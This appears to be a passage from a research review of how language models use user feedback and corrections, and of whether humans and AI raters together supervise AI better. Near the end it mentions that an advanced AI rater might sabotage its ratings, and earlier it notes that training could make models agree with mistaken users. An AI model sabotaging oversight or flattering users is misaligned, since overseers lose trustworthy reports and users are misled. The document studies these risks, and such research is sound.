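The researchers tested the two vaguer kinds of complaint on only 400 answers. The paper's figures also vary. Its text gives 42.7% for Qwen with no feedback and 77.9% with the fix, and its appendix gives lower results for Gemini with vaguer feedback. The three kinds of feedback rank in the same order throughout.

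For a more realistic test, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 1,000 complaints from public collections of people's conversations with chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not. Qwen resolved 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. In 215 cases, Gemini succeeded only with the complaint, which implies that in about 25 it succeeded only without the complaint. So the recovery rate was about 72% and the disruption rate about 4%, although some answers would have changed between any two attempts.

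The planted errors show how much a correct complaint helps, but not how often an ordinary user could make one. Gemini wrote the complaints knowing exactly what it had changed, while a user would first have to notice the mistake.

Real users wrote the other complaints, but the scoring of their conversations is less reliable. The judge decided whether the revision did what the user had asked, so a model that had read the request had an advantage, even if the user was mistaken. The researchers compared the judge's decisions with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations, so the gains of 19 and 27 points are much less certain than they look.

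### When the complaint is mistaken

Every planted-error answer contained a mistake, so the complaints could not be false alarms. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that when researchers told a chemistry model its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, complaining about every answer helps only if the model fails more than 79% to 84% of the time. The model failed 58% to 71% of the time, so indiscriminate complaints lowered its accuracy.

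A user who complains selectively could still help. Suppose the model gives wrong answers 60% of the time, and a complaint corrects 6% of wrong answers and turns 27% of right ones wrong. The user then helps on balance only if they are more than three times as likely to complain about a wrong answer as about a right one. Being that selective is easy when a wrong answer makes a program crash, but much harder when the question is about chemistry the user cannot judge.

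### Why AI judges preferred the uncorrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which of two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. For the planted errors, it rated Gemini 3 Flash's revision made without feedback as better in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback as better in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. For the real conversations, it rated the revision made without feedback as better in 55.4% of cases and the one made with feedback as better in 32.5%.

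Many of these choices may have been reasonable, because both revisions often fixed the problem. The researchers also looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed it. The judge chose that revision in 54.6% of such cases with planted errors and 34% of those from real conversations. The second figure is hard to interpret because the researchers used the weaker scoring method to decide which revision had fixed the problem.

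The judge makes mistakes partly because models have trouble recognising corrections they could not have made. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of Qwen's revisions, only one of which had fixed the error. It chose the right one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

Style also seems to have influenced the judge. Revisions made without feedback more often improved tone and formatting, while those made with feedback more often changed the content. A reader who misses a wrong number in a polished answer will think that answer is better. But when the two versions were nearly identical, the judge preferred the original to the corrupted answer at least 96.6% of the time. Anyone who used such a judge to measure the value of users' corrections could conclude that the corrections did harm when they had helped.

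### Models that do not use good feedback

Models often fail to reach a correct answer even with excellent feedback. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, trivia and the multiplication of five-digit numbers. The models had up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and any available full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer.

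Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. It levelled off below the score the models would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. On the mathematics competition AIME, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below this ceiling, a gap of about five to seven of the 30 problems. On GPQA's science questions, the shortfall was 3% to 8%. Explanations still worked much better than only telling the model its answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% on AIME with explanations and about 47% without them.

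For four of the tasks, Jiang and colleagues classified the problems that the two Claude versions never solved. In 63% to 100% of these problems, depending on the task and model, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to use it. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two wrong options.

The researchers ruled out several explanations. A model's confidence in its first answer did not predict whether feedback would help. The subject's popularity on Wikipedia, which they used to estimate the model's familiarity with it, did not predict this either, and the number of reasoning steps made little difference. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few unusually hard questions did not explain the failures. Making a model generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried narrowed the gap but did not close it.

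Some of what the researchers call resistance may be inability. A model can accept that a step is wrong and still not find the right one. No model exceeded 20% on a version of the multiplication task with unfamiliar rules, probably because none could do the arithmetic reliably. The classification does not separate models that ignored the feedback from models that tried to follow it and failed.

### Results from newer models

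Some later models can fix almost everything missing from their answers when told what it is. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored answers to 1,000 problems against checklists of about ten requirements each. When Claude Opus 4.1 was told which requirements it had missed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4% by the fifth turn. Without this guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 points over five turns. Naming a missed requirement may give away part of the answer, so using this feedback is probably easier than repairing a faulty argument.

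In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard reasoning problems, with a teacher that could see the solution or test results. All four models still left many problems unsolved after several rounds of feedback. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong formula three times despite two detailed corrections.

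The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations like these, rewarding it when it eventually reached the right answer. It nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult mathematics, and its average score on three other kinds of problem rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. So training can improve a model's ability to use feedback. Klissarov and colleagues warn that the same training might also encourage a model to agree with users who are wrong.

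More detailed feedback does not always help. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 solved more planning puzzles as feedback became more informative with two kinds of prompt, but solved fewer as feedback became more informative when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) measured how much of the improvement comes from trying again. Thirteen models each acted as both student and teacher. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts. An automatic check ended the conversation as soon as the student answered correctly, so feedback could not lead it to change a correct answer.

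| Task | Retrying without feedback | Student's own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Visual pattern puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

The last column uses whichever teacher turned out best for each student, so it overstates what a typical teacher would achieve. The choice of student explained 77% to 96% of the variation in improvement, and the choice of teacher only 1% to 12%. Skill at a task helps a teacher, but when Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers, the one that was worse at solving the problems still led to better results in 29% to 41% of cases.

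### Combining human and AI judgments

People can also contribute by judging only the cases that are difficult for an AI model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue that people and AI raters have different strengths, so together they could supervise AI better than either alone. The researchers tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, which raters had to classify as accurate or inaccurate.

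An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That gain of 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences, may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same data, although a range of other cut-offs also raised accuracy.

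Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could see search results and quotations the AI rater had found. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they accepted more of its mistakes. In a later round, when people had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

Later attempts to repeat the gain on other tasks have mostly failed. Rishub Jain, a lead author of the DeepMind paper, also led these attempts and had good reason to hope they would succeed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 mini scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% in combination with people. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

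*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions from tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. People scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always trusting the right one would have scored 78.0%. But the combinations the researchers tested averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even when the researchers credited each combination with the selection rule that did best on the test.

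The 12.7% also overstates what people knew. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models made many mistakes, and a person who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right in about half the cases where the model is wrong. Help from AI made people's judgments less useful as a check. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without assistance, but only 20.6% when they could see three possible answers from Sonnet.

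### If AI becomes better at every part of the task

Critics object that such gains depend on people still being better than AI at some part of the work. For example, a person may catch some of the AI rater's mistakes by reading a quotation more carefully. Once AI is better at every part, the person may add nothing, much as human help stopped winning games in correspondence chess.

A performer who is better on average can still make mistakes that a weaker one would notice. Shi and colleagues found that errors correlated less between people and AI models (0.41) than between two different AI models (0.60), so a person may notice some mistakes that a second model would miss.

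These mistakes become rarer as AI improves, so even a careful person's false alarms may come to outnumber their justified objections. The person's objections are then useful only if they are easy to check.

Jain and colleagues add that an advanced AI rater might sabotage its ratings, so developers should not rely on AI raters alone. This is a good reason to want human oversight, but it does not show that people would catch the sabotage.

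### What only the user knows

Users also have information that a model would not have just by being more capable, such as what the work is for and the circumstances in which they will use it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out about 52% of the complaints they found because an AI model judged them to be matters of personal taste or circumstance. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The gains they measured therefore don't reflect the complaints where the user's advantage is clearest.

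Experiments with AI teachers confirm that a coach can contribute information without being more capable than the student. Klissarov and colleagues could use the same model as teacher and student in training, as long as the teacher had the solution. Cupiał and colleagues had four models from one family teach each other linguistic puzzles. The share of puzzles solved within ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3% when the teachers knew the answers. Reference solutions made almost no difference in programming, where the teachers could already see test results. Users are in a similar position to the teachers with answers when the model lacks information about the users' own plans.

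Jain and colleagues argue that people are right by definition about their own preferences. People can still describe their preferences badly or change their minds, and an AI system that has read someone's messages and files may predict many of that person's preferences. As AI systems gain access to more of this material, users will have less to add. But people form some aims only after the work has started. For example, a client might see the first draft of a brochure and realise that it should address a different audience.

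An AI system could get much of this information by asking. However, Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents rarely asked for clarification, which leaves developers to supply the missing information later through corrections. The most common kind of user had a stable goal and kept correcting the details.

A user who knows what the work is for can judge whether it is suitable, but not always whether it is correct. For example, someone who has an AI system prepare their tax return can point out that it left out a second job, but may not know whether it applied the right rule to the income from that job.
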